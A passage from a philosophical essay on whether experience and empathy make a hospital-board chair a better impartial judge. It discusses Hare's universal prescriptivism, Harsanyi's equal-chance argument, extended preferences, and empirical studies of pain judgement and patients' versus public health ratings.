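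But he could do the two in turn. He could let himself feel her agony for a second and hate it, then go back to being himself and enjoy remembering how bad it was. If he no longer fully understands her suffering once the feeling has faded, then by the time a judge who has visited the ward votes, he no longer fully understands it either.

Acquaintance of Atiq's kind would do better, because the sadist would share the victim's aversion for as long as her pain lasted. But he might still want to continue more than he wanted to stop. And someone acquainted with everybody's feelings would also feel the sadist's wish to hurt people. Atiq replies that a utilitarian counts the sadist's wishes too and lets other people's needs outweigh them, and that the sadist probably wouldn't have such wishes if he knew what his victims were suffering. But acquaintance would supply only the wishes, and somebody would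 still have to weigh them. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare offered an argument meant to produce both the concern and the weighing.

### Being in everyone's position

Hare spent three and a half years as a prisoner of the Japanese, including eight months as a labourer on the railway from Siam into Burma. In an unpublished paper of 1949–50, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* quotes, he imagined an interpreter trying to persuade a camp commander not to send sick men out to work. The interpreter gets the commander to picture what will happen to the men, but can then only leave him to choose. By the time he wrote *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare believed that logic could constrain the commander's choice.

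His example there is a motorist who wants to move somebody else's bicycle to park. According to Hare, if I am the motorist and say that I ought to move it, I am prescribing the same act for every situation exactly like this one, whoever is in it. In one of these situations I am the cyclist, with his body, character and wishes. I therefore have to ask whether I can accept having the bicycle moved in that situation too.

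Hare answers with a principle that the philosopher Allan Gibbard later named conditional reflection. According to this principle, insofar as I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical situation, I must now have a preference about that situation, in the same direction and of the same strength. Once I fully know how much the cyclist minds, I mind equally about the case in which I am him. Since both preferences are now mine, I can settle the matter as I would if the bicycle were my own and I had to weigh the nuisance of moving it against that of not being able to park.

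This procedure is supposed to favour whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone an act affects, taken together. That is preference utilitarianism, which Hare thought he had derived from the meaning of "ought" and "I" and the facts about what people prefer. He largely took for granted that the strength of different people's preferences can be measured on one scale.

Hare called someone who thinks in this way an archangel, and someone who relies on simple principles a prole. He thought everybody has to play both roles at different times. An archangel might find cases in which the chair could safely vote on his own sister's treatment, but the chair had better follow a rule against it, because people are good at finding exceptions that suit them. Bernard Williams, a former pupil of Hare's, objected that nobody can see a situation through such a commitment while also regarding the commitment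 as a mere means to satisfying preferences. Hare compared the thinker to a military commander, who can think about tactics and the overall aim of victory at the same time.

Conditional reflection turns knowledge into concern. Hare thought it was true by definition, because thinking of an imagined person as "I" already means taking his side. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, doubts this and brings up the sadist again. I know that if I were a sadist I would want to cause pain, but that doesn't make me want now to be allowed to cause pain if I become one. Rabinowicz suggests that the principle needs qualifying, and that it may be a standard for rational, well-integrated people more than a truth about the word "I".

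The principle also leaves open what sort of knowledge it requires. It mentions only what I would prefer and how strongly, and the patients can tell the chair that. But Hare held that I haven't fully represented someone's situation to myself unless I feel the preference as intensely as he does, and that I can't know what someone's suffering is like without knowing what it is like to suffer in that way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this fits suffering better than preferences in general, since people have many preferences that they seldom or never feel. The woman with back pain may want her grandson to have her house, and have arranged her whole life around it, without any feeling for the chair to reproduce. She can simply tell him about that preference, but by Hare's standard he can't fully represent her wish to be free of the pain without knowing what it is like to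 suffer as she does.

### Preferences that never meet

Rabinowicz finds a gap in the argument even if we grant conditional reflection, and he credits the point to two earlier critics, Schueler and Persson. He imagines a lecturer who would like to cycle to work because the weather is beautiful, but two students already waiting for him there would prefer him to drive. The lecturer's preference for cycling has a strength of +4, and the students' preferences about his cycling have strengths of −3 and −2. The total is −1, so a preference utilitarian would tell him to drive. Hare would have him imagine being each student in turn and so acquire their preferences. He would then have preferences of +4, −3 and −2 himself, and would decide to drive.

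But these preferences are about different situations. The +4 concerns the actual morning, the −3 concerns an imaginary morning on which he is one of the students, and the −2 concerns an imaginary morning on which he is the other student. If he cycles, he gets what he wants on the actual morning and frustrates neither of the other preferences, because the imaginary mornings never happen. Rabinowicz calls this the No-Conflict Problem.

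Hare could answer that a moral judgement has to be the same for all three situations, so the lecturer must extend one of his preferences to all of them. But when he extends the +4, he weighs it against the −3 in one imaginary situation and the −2 in the other, and it outweighs each separately. He never adds the −3 and −2 together, though their total would outweigh the +4. This method gives the utilitarian answer when there is only one student, but it can give the wrong answer when there are two or more.

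Persson suggested that the lecturer pretend not to know which of the three situations is actual, and treat them as equally likely. The average of his preferences is then −1/3, so he drives. This is much the same as Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone. Hare didn't want to rest morality on a pretence, and Rabinowicz agrees that someone who only pretends to accept the premises wouldn't really accept the conclusion.

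Rabinowicz and a colleague, Bertil Strömberg, had earlier proposed that the lecturer look for a single preference, of strength *x*, to hold about all three situations, while changing his existing preferences as little as possible. One way to measure the change is to square the differences and add them up:

(4 − *x*)² + (−3 − *x*)² + (−2 − *x*)²

This sum is smallest when *x* is the average, −1/3, so the lecturer drives. But he could add up the differences without squaring them, and then the total is smallest at the middle value instead. With preferences of +6, 0 and −3, the average is +1, which favours the act. The middle value is 0, and would still be 0 if the 6 were 6,000. So the argument leads to utilitarianism only with the right measure of change, and Rabinowicz doesn't know what makes that measure right. It puzzles him that the utilitarian answer comes from squaring, which gives extra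 weight to large differences and so looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians don't have.

Rabinowicz also considers a suggestion by Daniel Elstein that stays closer to Hare. The lecturer first turns each preference into a partial moral claim about all three situations. In each situation, one claim favours cycling with strength 4, and two oppose it with strengths 3 and 2. He then weighs these claims and gets −1 each time. Rabinowicz can't say why someone should turn each preference into a moral claim before weighing them, and an egoist would certainly ask for a reason.

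### Imagining being him, and imagining him

Zeno Vendler, a philosopher of language, thought there was no gap to fill. When the lecturer imagines being one of the students, he pictures this same morning as the student experiences it, not a different morning on which he has become someone else. Like Atiq, Vendler relied on Hume's failure to find a self. He argued that the word "I" has no content of its own that could move from one person to another. If so, all three preferences are about the same morning, and they do conflict.

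Rabinowicz finds this very attractive, but he thinks it removes the lecturer's reason to acquire the students' preferences. Conditional reflection is plausible because people care about themselves, even in situations they will never be in. The lecturer may well care about being kept waiting if he were a student. On Vendler's account, though, he is imagining just the student, so he can see how the morning looks to her and still care only about his ride.

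So the lecturer has a reason to care if he imagines himself in the student's place, but his preferences don't conflict, whereas if he imagines the student herself, the preferences would conflict but he has been given no reason to adopt hers. Either version would be enough for a lecturer who already cared about his students as much as himself, but Hare was trying to show that knowledge and logic are enough without that concern. Nobody has acquaintance of Atiq's kind, which would solve the problem by giving the lecturer the student's impatience directly rather than through his concern for himself.

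Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, defends a more modest argument of the same type, which applies to what people would prescribe. Hare treated prescriptions as expressions of preference, but Daskal separates the two because a person can stand back from something he wants and decline to prescribe it. This argument rules out some moral judgements but doesn't lead to utilitarianism by itself, though Daskal thinks it can form part of a larger case for utilitarianism.

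It also allows a judge to give people's interests more weight than they do, if he thinks conditioning has taught them to undervalue themselves. Suppose a patient's family has told her for years that she makes a fuss. She may say that her pain hardly matters, and the chair would be right not to copy that into his own preferences. But he has to decide whose wishes are well informed and whose come from being told to keep quiet. Knowing what she prefers doesn't settle that, so he has to rely on some values of his own.

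### Whoever is in the room

Suppose the chair's hour with the woman has the effect these philosophers hope for. He forgets about lunch, feels distressed on her behalf, and badly wants her to be treated. He hasn't yet spoken to anyone on the hearing list.

Atiq argues that this kind of concern can be impartial. A selfish choice essentially refers to oneself, as when a scientist wants to make a great discovery and hopes that none of her colleagues will make it. Someone who wants a pain to stop need not be thinking about whose it is. The chair's wish might pass this test, because he wants this pain to stop and it doesn't matter to him that the woman is a neighbour or a stranger, or that the distress he feels is his own.

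By Gert's definition, though, he is no longer impartial between the two lists, because his preference depends on which person he met. If he had taken the other staircase and spent the hour with the man who has stopped going to family dinners, he would want the hearing programme just as badly.

Hare's archangel avoids this by taking up every position with equal thoroughness, so the resulting concern is impartial. A human being who takes up only some positions thoroughly may judge less impartially than someone who takes up none. Under the principle, I take on a preference *insofar as* I fully know it. A chair who knows one patient's wish thoroughly, and the others' only from a questionnaire, will therefore take on that patient's wish at full strength and the others' faintly. Experiments are needed to show how strongly people favour those they have been led to empathise with, but nothing in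 the principle would correct a chair who favoured one patient in this way.

Magnus Vinding holds that compassion isn't a sufficient basis for helping others and needs what he calls consistency. In *A convergence of moral motivations*, he starts from his knowledge that his own intense suffering feels bad and is worth avoiding. Consistency then requires him to think the same about other people's suffering. Mary had to draw this inference after the burn. It doesn't begin with any particular other person, so the chair can draw it from his own toothache and apply it to patients he will never meet.

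A person can also accept that inference without feeling any concern. The chair can work out whose suffering counts by being consistent, and the hour on the ward gives him a stronger wish to do something about it. He can keep that wish and still correct whom he directs it towards. He learns from the woman's story what a line in the questionnaire, such as "wakes most nights", may mean, and he can read that line the same way wherever it appears on the pain list. He can then spend an hour with the man from the hearing list to find out what "avoids social occasions" means.

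## Comparing gains and losses between people

The chair has now spent an hour with a patient from each list, and he wants both of them treated. Then the finance director corrects her estimate. For the same money, the hospital could relieve the pain of 100 people or restore the hearing of 120. When the numbers were equal, the chair only had to know which condition was worse, and seven of the eleven patients with both conditions had said they would rather be rid of the pain. Since the hospital could treat more people for hearing loss, he now also has to know how much worse the pain is.

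He still has to make this comparison even if he keeps his own interests out of the decision. If he votes for pain relief, he treats the gain to 100 people as at least as important as the gain to 120 others.

Many economists have hoped to avoid such comparisons. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi began by noting that the old idea of adding up people's happiness had not survived criticism by Vilfredo Pareto's school. By Pareto's test, a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. That test can't help the chair, because whichever programme he chooses, the people on the other list do worse than they might have done. He could ask what each patient would pay for treatment, but a barrister can offer more for her hearing than a cleaner can for his back. Greaves and Lederman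 point out in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016) that economists who add up sums of money implicitly assume an extra dollar does everyone the same amount of good.

Greaves and Lederman distinguish comparisons of level (who is better off) from comparisons of units (who gains more). In their example of the second kind, Donald gives five dollars towards a mosquito net because he believes that the child who sleeps under it will gain far more than he loses. The chair also needs a comparison of units, because the pain patients might be the worse-off group and still gain less from treatment.

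### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi proposed that a judge imagine having an equal chance of becoming each of the people affected, and ask which outcome he would prefer. The economist William Vickrey had suggested something similar in 1945, and later compared his chooser to an immigrant who must pick a country without knowing what income he will have there. The main difference, as Mongin (2001) explains in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, is that Vickrey's chooser keeps his own tastes, whereas Harsanyi's takes on the tastes of whoever he becomes. In Vickrey's version, the chair would fear losing his concerts whichever deaf patient he became, while in Harsanyi's he might become the woman who never cared for music and misses the tone of her husband's voice.

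According to the standard theory of rational choice under risk, a person should weigh each possible result by its probability. If there are *n* people, the judge has a 1/*n* chance of being each, so he should rank outcomes by the average:

W(x) = (1/n) Σ Uᵢ(x)

Here x is an outcome, such as the hospital funding the pain programme, and Uᵢ(x) is how well off person *i* is in that outcome. The sign Σ means that the judge adds these numbers up for all *n* people. Harsanyi concluded that an impartial judge would choose the outcome with the highest average, which is a form of utilitarianism. (Rawls refused to let his parties assign probabilities.)

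To apply the formula, the judge needs what economists call extended preferences. These are preferences between pairs of an outcome and a person, rather than between outcomes alone. Someone who prefers (x, *i*) to (y, *j*) would rather be person *i* in outcome x than person *j* in outcome y. The chair has an extended preference if he would rather be the woman with untreated back pain than the man who, untreated, can't follow the conversation at dinner. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a devout Muslim eats pork and a devout Hindu eats beef, and the judge has to say which of them he would rather be, given that he would hold that person's faith.

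Harsanyi described two ways a judge could form such preferences, and they differ on whether he needs experience. In some passages, the judge uses "imaginative empathy": he imagines being another person, with that person's upbringing and values. In others, as Mongin stresses, the judge uses psychological laws to work out how satisfied someone with a given history would be in a given situation. That judge doesn't have to enter anybody's state of mind and could work from facts alone. But he would need a psychology precise enough to predict everyone's satisfaction, which Harsanyi admitted was far-fetched. Since nobody has such a psychology, most of the discussion has been about imaginative empathy.

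### Sue Dean and Cleopatra

Matthew Adler's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* raises two objections to the empathic version. The first concerns attributes that the judge couldn't have had while remaining the same person. Adler's example is Sue Dean, born in 1980, who must say whether she would rather be Cleopatra, imprisoned for life by the Romans, or Shakespeare, short of money but happily married. Sue could have been rich or poor, but she could hardly have been born in the first century BC.

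Sue might leave out the attributes she could not possibly have and imagine having only the rest of Cleopatra's. Adler replies that some of the omitted attributes might matter to how well Cleopatra's life goes, and that Sue may barely be able to imagine some of the others, such as being a man in Shakespeare's case. If she instead compared only what the lives felt like, she would have to rate Shakespeare's life no higher than that of "Fakespeare", who has all the same experiences, including the belief that he is writing masterpieces, but whose plays are bad.

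Or Sue might think "I am Cleopatra" as an actor does, without supposing that Sue Dean was ever queen of Egypt. Adler worries that Sue, knowing who she is, would be responding to a story. People often want things from stories that they don't want from life. Sue might prefer the story of an addict who is killed just as she resolves to recover over the story of a contented accountant, because the first is more dramatic.

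Greaves and Lederman defend this last approach. They borrow David Lewis's example of Heimson, a madman who believes that he is the philosopher Hume. Heimson can believe this about himself without believing the odder claim that Heimson is Hume. If he can have that belief, Sue can have the matching preference without forgetting who she is, just as a sick woman can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick. This seems right, and it answers the charge that extended preferences make no sense. But it doesn't show that such preferences are a good guide to how well people's lives go, which Adler disputes in his second objection.

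People prefer things for many reasons, and some have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Adler imagines two criminals, one of whom goes to prison while the other escapes punishment. A judge with strong views about justice might sincerely prefer to be the one in prison. It would be absurd to conclude from this that the prisoner is better off. The chair could make the same mistake if one of the pain patients had hurt his back while driving drunk. The chair might feel that in that man's place he would deserve the pain and ought to put up with it, and so count its relief as a smaller gain.

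### Concern in place of projection

Adler proposes replacing empathy with sympathy. Sue compares two outcomes for Cleopatra by asking which she would want for Cleopatra's sake if she cared about nobody else. She doesn't have to be Cleopatra, so it no longer matters when either of them was born. Concern for a person also tends to exclude the wrong reasons, because someone who cares only about the drunk driver will want his back to stop hurting.

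This works less well between two people. Sue can't care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, any more than she can be both calm and panicky. So Adler instead asks her to judge which of the two is better off, guided by the same views about what makes a life go well. Critics may call this circular, since it explains who is better off by appealing to people's judgements about who is better off. Adler compares it to colour. Saying that an object is red if it looks red to normal observers is still informative, because we can ask them.

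Greaves and Lederman object that a judgement isn't a preference, so relying on one means giving up on building comparisons of welfare from preferences alone. That is a serious loss for some economists, but hardly for the chair, who only wants to know which patients would gain more. Under Adler's proposal he no longer needs to become another person, but he still has to find out how that person is doing. Sympathy gives him the right aim, but he can't learn from it how much the woman's pain matters to her.

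### Olga and Neil

Suppose a judge had no such difficulty, because he knew what every life was like. Harsanyi thought that all fully informed judges would have the same extended preferences. In his view, two judges could disagree only if they had overlooked some of the causes of people's wants.

Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Olga values understanding above money and would rather be an academic, while Neil has the opposite priorities and would rather be a banker. Olga can learn everything about how bankers come to love banking and still not want to be a banker who loves it. She may even think so little of bankers' ambitions that, if she had to have them, she would rather not achieve them. Greaves and Lederman accept that Olga needs empathy to understand what she is judging. But two people can imagine the same life equally well and react to it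 differently. Mongin makes the same point by altering a fable by La Fontaine so that a rich, worried banker and a poor, cheerful shoemaker would each rather be the other, though neither is mistaken about what the other's life is like.

Disagreement of this kind is awkward for the theory that a person is better off the more she gets of what she herself prefers. Take two people, Ann and Ben, and two possible worlds, w and z. Ann prefers w for herself and so does Ben. But everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Ann in z than Ben in w, and would rather be Ben in z than Ann in w. If we respect both what each wants for themselves and what everyone agrees on, we have to say that:

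1. Ann in w is better off than Ann in z.
2. Ann in z is better off than Ben in w.
3. Ben in w is better off than Ben in z.
4. Ben in z is better off than Ann in w.

These comparisons form a cycle, but "better off than" can't be cyclic. Ann and Ben needn't be confused, since each ranks the four possibilities consistently. They disagree only about which world would be better for somebody with Ann's life, or with Ben's.

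Greaves and Lederman argue that a theorist who builds comparisons out of extended preferences has three ways to respond to disagreement, all bad. First, she can let the disagreement stand and sometimes overrule what people want for their own lives, which abandons the theory she was defending. Second, she can require rational people to follow the facts about who is better off where such facts exist, and let them differ elsewhere. Any remaining disagreement then implies that there is no fact. In a country of millions, somebody will think that education is a curse, so nobody could ever be better off for having more of it, and most other comparisons would fail in the same way. (Adler suggests a rule with a similar risk, that one person is at least as well off as another only if all the judges agree.) Third, she can require rational preferences to match the facts exactly. Everyone would then agree,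 but her account would be circular, because she would be explaining who is better off by what rational people prefer, and who is rational by whether they prefer what is better.

The trilemma is a problem for a theory of what comparisons between people consist in, but it isn't a reason to think that nobody can make them. Greaves and Lederman think some comparisons are obviously true, including Donald's. The chair may never meet someone with Olga's view of this question, because hardly anyone admires pain. But two board members could know both conditions thoroughly and still disagree, because one cares more about bodily comfort and the other more about conversation.

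### What a judge who had lived every life would still lack

If the chair had lived the life of every patient on both lists, and remembered them all accurately, he would no longer have to guess what it is like to wake at three, or struggle to imagine attributes very different from his own. Adler's first objection would no longer apply either, since the chair would not need to imagine being anyone else.

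He could still prefer things for the wrong reasons, since remembering the drunk driver's pain wouldn't stop him from thinking the driver deserved it. He could also disagree with an equally experienced colleague, as Olga does with Neil, and he would still have to decide how much weight to give each person.

Harsanyi's formula gives everyone the same weight, 1/*n*, because the judge has an equal chance of being each person. Mongin doubts that ignorance justifies this. Not knowing which patient I will be doesn't require me to think all of them equally likely. I might have a hunch that I will be on the pain list, and on the usual view of rational belief that wouldn't be an error. My average would then give the pain patients extra weight. One can rule out such hunches by insisting that everyone's interests count equally, but then equal treatment is a premise of the argument, not a conclusion.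 Mongin concludes that Harsanyi doesn't fully derive utilitarianism from impartiality. If judges also differ in their extended preferences, each has his own formula.

For the chair, this is more a point about the order of reasons than a practical obstacle. He has other grounds for giving strangers on both lists equal weight, and experience would not add to them. Experience does matter for the numbers he puts into the formula, and errors in those numbers can change his vote.

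### Uneven ignorance

The following figures are invented. The scale for how well off a patient is runs from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (full health). In this example, relief from pain actually raises each patient on the first list by 0.40, and restored hearing raises each patient on the second by 0.30. The chair multiplies his estimate of the gain by the number of people who would get it.

| The chair's estimates | Pain relief, 100 people | Hearing, 120 people | Larger total |
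|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.40 × 100 = 40 | 0.30 × 120 = 36 | Pain relief |
| Both half the true figure | 0.20 × 100 = 20 | 0.15 × 120 = 18 | Pain relief |
| Only pain too low | 0.30 × 100 = 30 | 0.30 × 120 = 36 | Hearing |

(Harsanyi's averages come out in the same order. Spread over all 220 patients, the true gains are about 0.18 each from pain relief and 0.16 each from hearing.)

In the second row, the chair is badly wrong about both conditions but votes for the right programme. His estimates are more accurate in the third row, where he is exactly right about hearing and a quarter too low about pain, yet he votes for the wrong programme.

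More generally, suppose he judges the gain from pain relief to be *p* times its true size and the gain from hearing to be *h* times its true size. He then compares 40*p* with 36*h*, and chooses wrongly whenever *p*/*h* is below 0.9. If he underrates both pain and deafness by half, he still chooses correctly. But if he is right about deafness, underrating pain by a little more than a tenth reverses his vote.

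So a judge who lacks experience of both conditions may be fairer than one who has had only one of them. Suppose the chair had been deaf for a year in his thirties and had never had worse pain than toothache. His colleagues would probably think him especially well qualified. But he would be likely to give deafness its full weight and still underrate pain, which puts him in the third row. He needn't favour deaf people, and he is still impartial in Gert's sense. But his ignorance puts the people on the pain list at a disadvantage every time he votes, much as it would if he disliked them.

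Equal ignorance of both groups is harmless only under two conditions. First, the chair's errors must be proportional to the true gains. If he overrated each person's gain by 0.25 instead, he would get totals of 65 for pain relief and 66 for hearing, and choose wrongly, because the hearing list has twenty more people whose gains he overrates. Second, the same proportional error must apply to every option. Suppose the board could also spend the money on knee operations, with a true total gain of 30. The chair has had his own knee done and estimates this total correctly. If he still halves the other two, he compares 20 for pain relief, 18 for hearing and 30 for knees. He then votes for knees, the worst of the three, because he underrates only the treatments he knows less well. Judges usually face this problem, since almost any budget includes something familiar.

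### One scale for everyone

The chair could try to gain the missing experience, but he can't safely do it for one list at a time. He would do better to replace his own estimates with the patients' reports for both conditions, provided all the patients use the same scale.

The theory of risk that Harsanyi used provides one way to set up such a scale. A patient imagines an operation that will either cure her completely or kill her, and gives the highest risk of death she would accept. If that risk is 40 per cent, and a complete cure counts as 1 and death as 0, the operation is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 to her. At that risk she is indifferent between having the operation and continuing to live with her pain, so her life with pain also counts as 0.6, and a cure would raise her by 0.40. If the patients on the hearing list would accept a 30 per cent risk on average, the chair has the figures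 in the first row of the table without needing to know what either condition is like.

But a patient's answer also depends on how she feels about risk. Many of the people on the pain list have had operations that failed, and they may have become wary of surgeons. If they would accept only a 30 per cent risk, although their pain is as bad as ever, the chair will write down 0.30 and be back in the third row. Sen and the economist John Weymark made a general form of this objection to Harsanyi, arguing that he had never shown that numbers drawn from choices under risk measure how well off people are. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that before anyone had such numbers, words like "well-being" weren't precise enough for there to be a further fact about whether one gain was exactly twice as large as another. That may clear Harsanyi of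 a confusion, but it doesn't help the chair if the two lists differ in their attitude to surgery, since he has good reason to think that being wary of surgeons is different from being in worse or milder pain.

Greaves accepts a second objection to Harsanyi's conclusion. Each patient's answers fix the relative sizes of gains within her own life, but they don't show that the distance from 0 to 1 is as large for her as for anyone else. An old man who is tired of living and a young mother both put death at 0 and health at 1, though she may have far more to lose. Without a further assumption, the chair can justify only a weighted sum, in which he multiplies each person's figures by an unknown number. If the right multiplier for the pain list were less than nine tenths of the right one for the hearing list, he should vote for hearing. This is the same threshold as before, because a mismatch between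 people's scales has exactly the same effect on the comparison as uneven ignorance.

So reports can correct the chair's error only if equal differences on the scale stand for equal differences in how well off people are. He could meet this condition by ruling that everybody's distance from 0 to 1 counts the same. Greaves and Lederman mention a similar approach, which locates each person's situation by its place in her own ranking of all the possibilities. They also suggest that there may be facts about how strongly people want things, which let us compare desires between people as well as within one person. We do say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than her brother does. If there are such facts, the patients' answers are imperfect evidence of them.

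The chair only needs the patients' rating scales to match on average between the lists. If some people on each list exaggerate and others play things down, this will largely cancel out among 100 or 120 of them. The scales would not match on average if the patients on one list were much older or more wary of surgeons. They also might not match if the pain ratings came from patients and the hearing ratings from a survey of the public, since the two groups often rate the same condition differently.

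The eleven patients who have both conditions can help him check, because each judges pain and deafness on the same scale, and any peculiarity in that scale affects both answers alike. Since the hearing programme would treat a fifth more people, he needs to know whether relief from pain is worth more than 1.2 times as much as restored hearing. He can ask these patients whether they would rather have five years without the pain or six years with their hearing. If nearly all choose five years without the pain, he has good evidence for the pain programme that doesn't depend on his imagination or on anyone's attitude to surgery.

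He still has to assume that the eleven are typical of the other patients, and they may not be. A woman who can't follow a conversation has one less distraction from her back pain, so it may bother her more than it bothers patients who can.

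## How experience and imagination affect human judges

If the eleven patients turn out not to be typical, the chair will have to rely on other people's ratings or on his own sense of how bad the two conditions are. Researchers have tested how well people make such judgements, with and without experience. Their studies of students, patients, couples and court judges can show whether experience makes ordinary people more accurate, more caring or less biased. We can't infer from them how a judge with perfect knowledge of every life would decide, because none of the participants had anything like the powers of Firth's ideal observer.

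### Judging pain without having felt it

A few real people, like Mary before her fictional cure, are born unable to feel pain, and may burn a hand or break a bone without noticing. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and colleagues compared a small group of these patients with people who feel pain normally. When asked how much painful situations described in words would hurt, the two groups gave much the same answers. They were also about equally likely to see pain in other people's faces. But when they watched video clips of people getting hurt, with no facial expressions or cries to show how much it hurt, the patients' pain ratings were significantly lower and varied more, and they reacted with less distress.

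The patients must have learned which injuries hurt most from what other people said and did. Their answers to the verbal questions are good evidence that someone can know roughly how bad an experience is without knowing what it is like. They had trouble with the video clips, which gave them no words or expressions to go on. The chair could have the same trouble with a patient who sits still and never complains.

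But the researchers compared the patients' answers with other people's estimates, not with anyone's actual pain. If most people underrate some kind of pain, a person who has learned about it from them will underrate it too. This is hardly a concern for burns, which nearly everyone has had, but it might be for twenty years of back pain.

Patients who scored higher for emotional empathy did better, giving higher pain ratings for both faces and clips. The comparison group showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues suggest that enough empathy can make up for the missing experience, but the more empathic patients may simply have spent years paying closer attention to people in pain.

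In a 2009 brain-imaging study by the same team, seeing others in pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in both the patients and the other participants, according to the review *Walking a fine line*. The Psychologist reported that only the patients' empathy scores were correlated with activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective. The other participants seemed to simulate the pain in a more bodily way. People born without a limb may do something similar to the patients. *Pain suffering and the self* describes evidence that they infer what an injury to that limb is like. These findings suggest that people can estimate pain in more than one way. They don't show that the patients know how pain feels, since the insula is active in many kinds of distress.

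### Ten minutes after the ice water

Unlike the patients, the chair has had toothache. His difficulty is that he had it years ago. Loran Nordgren and colleagues studied a similar difficulty in *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011). Whether an interrogation method legally counts as torture usually depends on how severe the pain is, and the officials who decide this are rarely in pain. In four experiments, people feeling a mild version of the pain a method causes were more likely than comfortable people to call the method torture or unethical.

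In one study, some participants judged the use of cold on prisoners while holding an arm in ice water. Others had taken their arm out ten minutes earlier, and their judgements were similar to those of people who had never put an arm in. The participants with cold arms might have exaggerated how severe the treatment was, but the fourth experiment led the researchers to conclude that the comfortable participants underestimated it. The researchers couldn't check either group's ratings against the real treatment.

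Firth required his observer to have every experience vividly in mind. If ten minutes is enough for an experience to lose its influence on a human judge, a chair who spent a year in severe pain at twenty may have little advantage over one who didn't, although he would still remember some facts about it. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) explain in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* that people can remember what distressed them and that it was the worst distress of their lives, but can't bring back the feeling. A former patient might therefore rank two experiences correctly and still misjudge how much worse one was than the other.

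This doesn't mean the chair should vote while in pain. A stiff neck on the morning of the meeting might make him rate the patients' pain more realistically, but it wouldn't improve his estimate of deafness. He could wear earplugs to compensate, but he couldn't tell whether an hour of earplugs matched a morning of neck pain.

### Imagining and asking

A chair who lacks an experience, or can't recall it, might try harder to imagine it. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described several tests of understanding other people to 336 people online. About two thirds expected participants to do better if they imagined the other person's perspective.

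The researchers then ran 25 experiments. Participants guessed emotions from photographs of faces and postures, tried to tell real smiles from fake ones, and predicted which films or jokes a stranger or a partner would like. In each experiment, the researchers told some participants to imagine being the other person and gave a control group no such instruction. Across all the experiments, participants told to imagine being the other person were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (−0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.32 to −0.13). Most of the individual experiments showed no reliable difference.

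The instructions made people somewhat less self-centred, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Married people tend to have similar opinions, so a husband who assumes that his wife agrees with him will often be right. If he tries to imagine her point of view instead, he may replace a good guess with a worse one.

In the last experiment, some people could also ask the person whose opinions they were predicting. The researchers recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would answer 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any method they liked. Others spent five minutes either writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner, or asking their partner about the statements. Two groups asked about only half of the statements, so the table gives two figures for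 them.

| What the predictor did | Answers exactly right, out of 20 | Answers the predictor thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined being the partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

People who imagined being their partner were no more accurate than people who could use any method, and they did significantly worse on another measure, the average distance between prediction and answer. People who asked their partner did much better but reported no more confidence than the others. In later experiments, people also undervalued asking when the other person was unfamiliar.

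Asking about half the statements helped people only with those statements. Similarly, if the chair visits the ward and asks the woman about her nights and her grandson, he shouldn't assume that he understands how her pain affects her marriage.

The experiment made asking look especially good, because a person can say whether she would like to spend a year in Paris more easily than she can say what three in the morning is like. The control groups were also already thinking about somebody else's mind, so the experiments don't show that a judge could do without imagination. Eyal and colleagues allow that taking citizens' perspectives may prompt a politician to use what he already knows about them. The chair would also need some imagination to understand the woman's answers, if Faulkner is right about how people learn from descriptions. But he would do better to ask her before he imagines her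 experience, so that he can use her answers to correct his picture of it.

### Whose ratings should count?

To compare treatments, health agencies need to rate each condition on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). They can get these ratings from patients who have the condition or from members of the public who read a description of it. The choice would be easy if both groups gave the same ratings, but meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, disagree about whether they do. In 2006, Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference between patients' and the public's ratings. In 2010, Peeters and Stiggelbout found that patients rated their own condition somewhat higher than the public did, though the gap depended on how people were asked.

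The average gap is only a few hundredths of a point, but it could reverse the chair's vote if he took the hearing figures from the public, who tend to see a larger benefit from treatment, and the pain figures from patients.

An average can also hide errors that differ from one condition to another. In 2012, Paul Dolan and Robert Metcalfe compared people's preferences between imagined health problems with the life satisfaction of people who had such problems. Relative to physical problems, mental health problems such as anxiety and depression mattered much more to life satisfaction than the preferences suggested. If this finding is right, the public's ignorance is uneven, like the chair's, and relying on its ratings would put depressed patients at a disadvantage.

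In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, asks patients to describe their health and then scores the descriptions using the public's values. Sweden's pricing agency has preferred values from people who have the condition. Supporters of the English approach point out that the public pays for the treatments and that most taxpayers don't know which illnesses they will get, which makes them a little like the parties behind Rawls's veil. This is a good reason to let the public decide how to spend the money, but it doesn't show that the public knows how bad each illness is. To spend the money well, the public might decide to ask patients how bad their illnesses are.

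The stronger objection to patients' ratings is that patients adapt. A man who has been deaf for ten years may rate his life at 0.9, which suggests that restoring his hearing would do him little good. He would have a stronger claim to treatment if he had coped less well. It matters how he adapted. If he learned to lip-read and found friends who face him when they talk, his life really has improved, and the public is wrong to imagine him as he was in his first month. If he has stopped expecting to follow conversations and no longer thinks about it, his rating leaves out part of his loss. Both men could give the same rating, so the chair would have to ask how each arrived at it.

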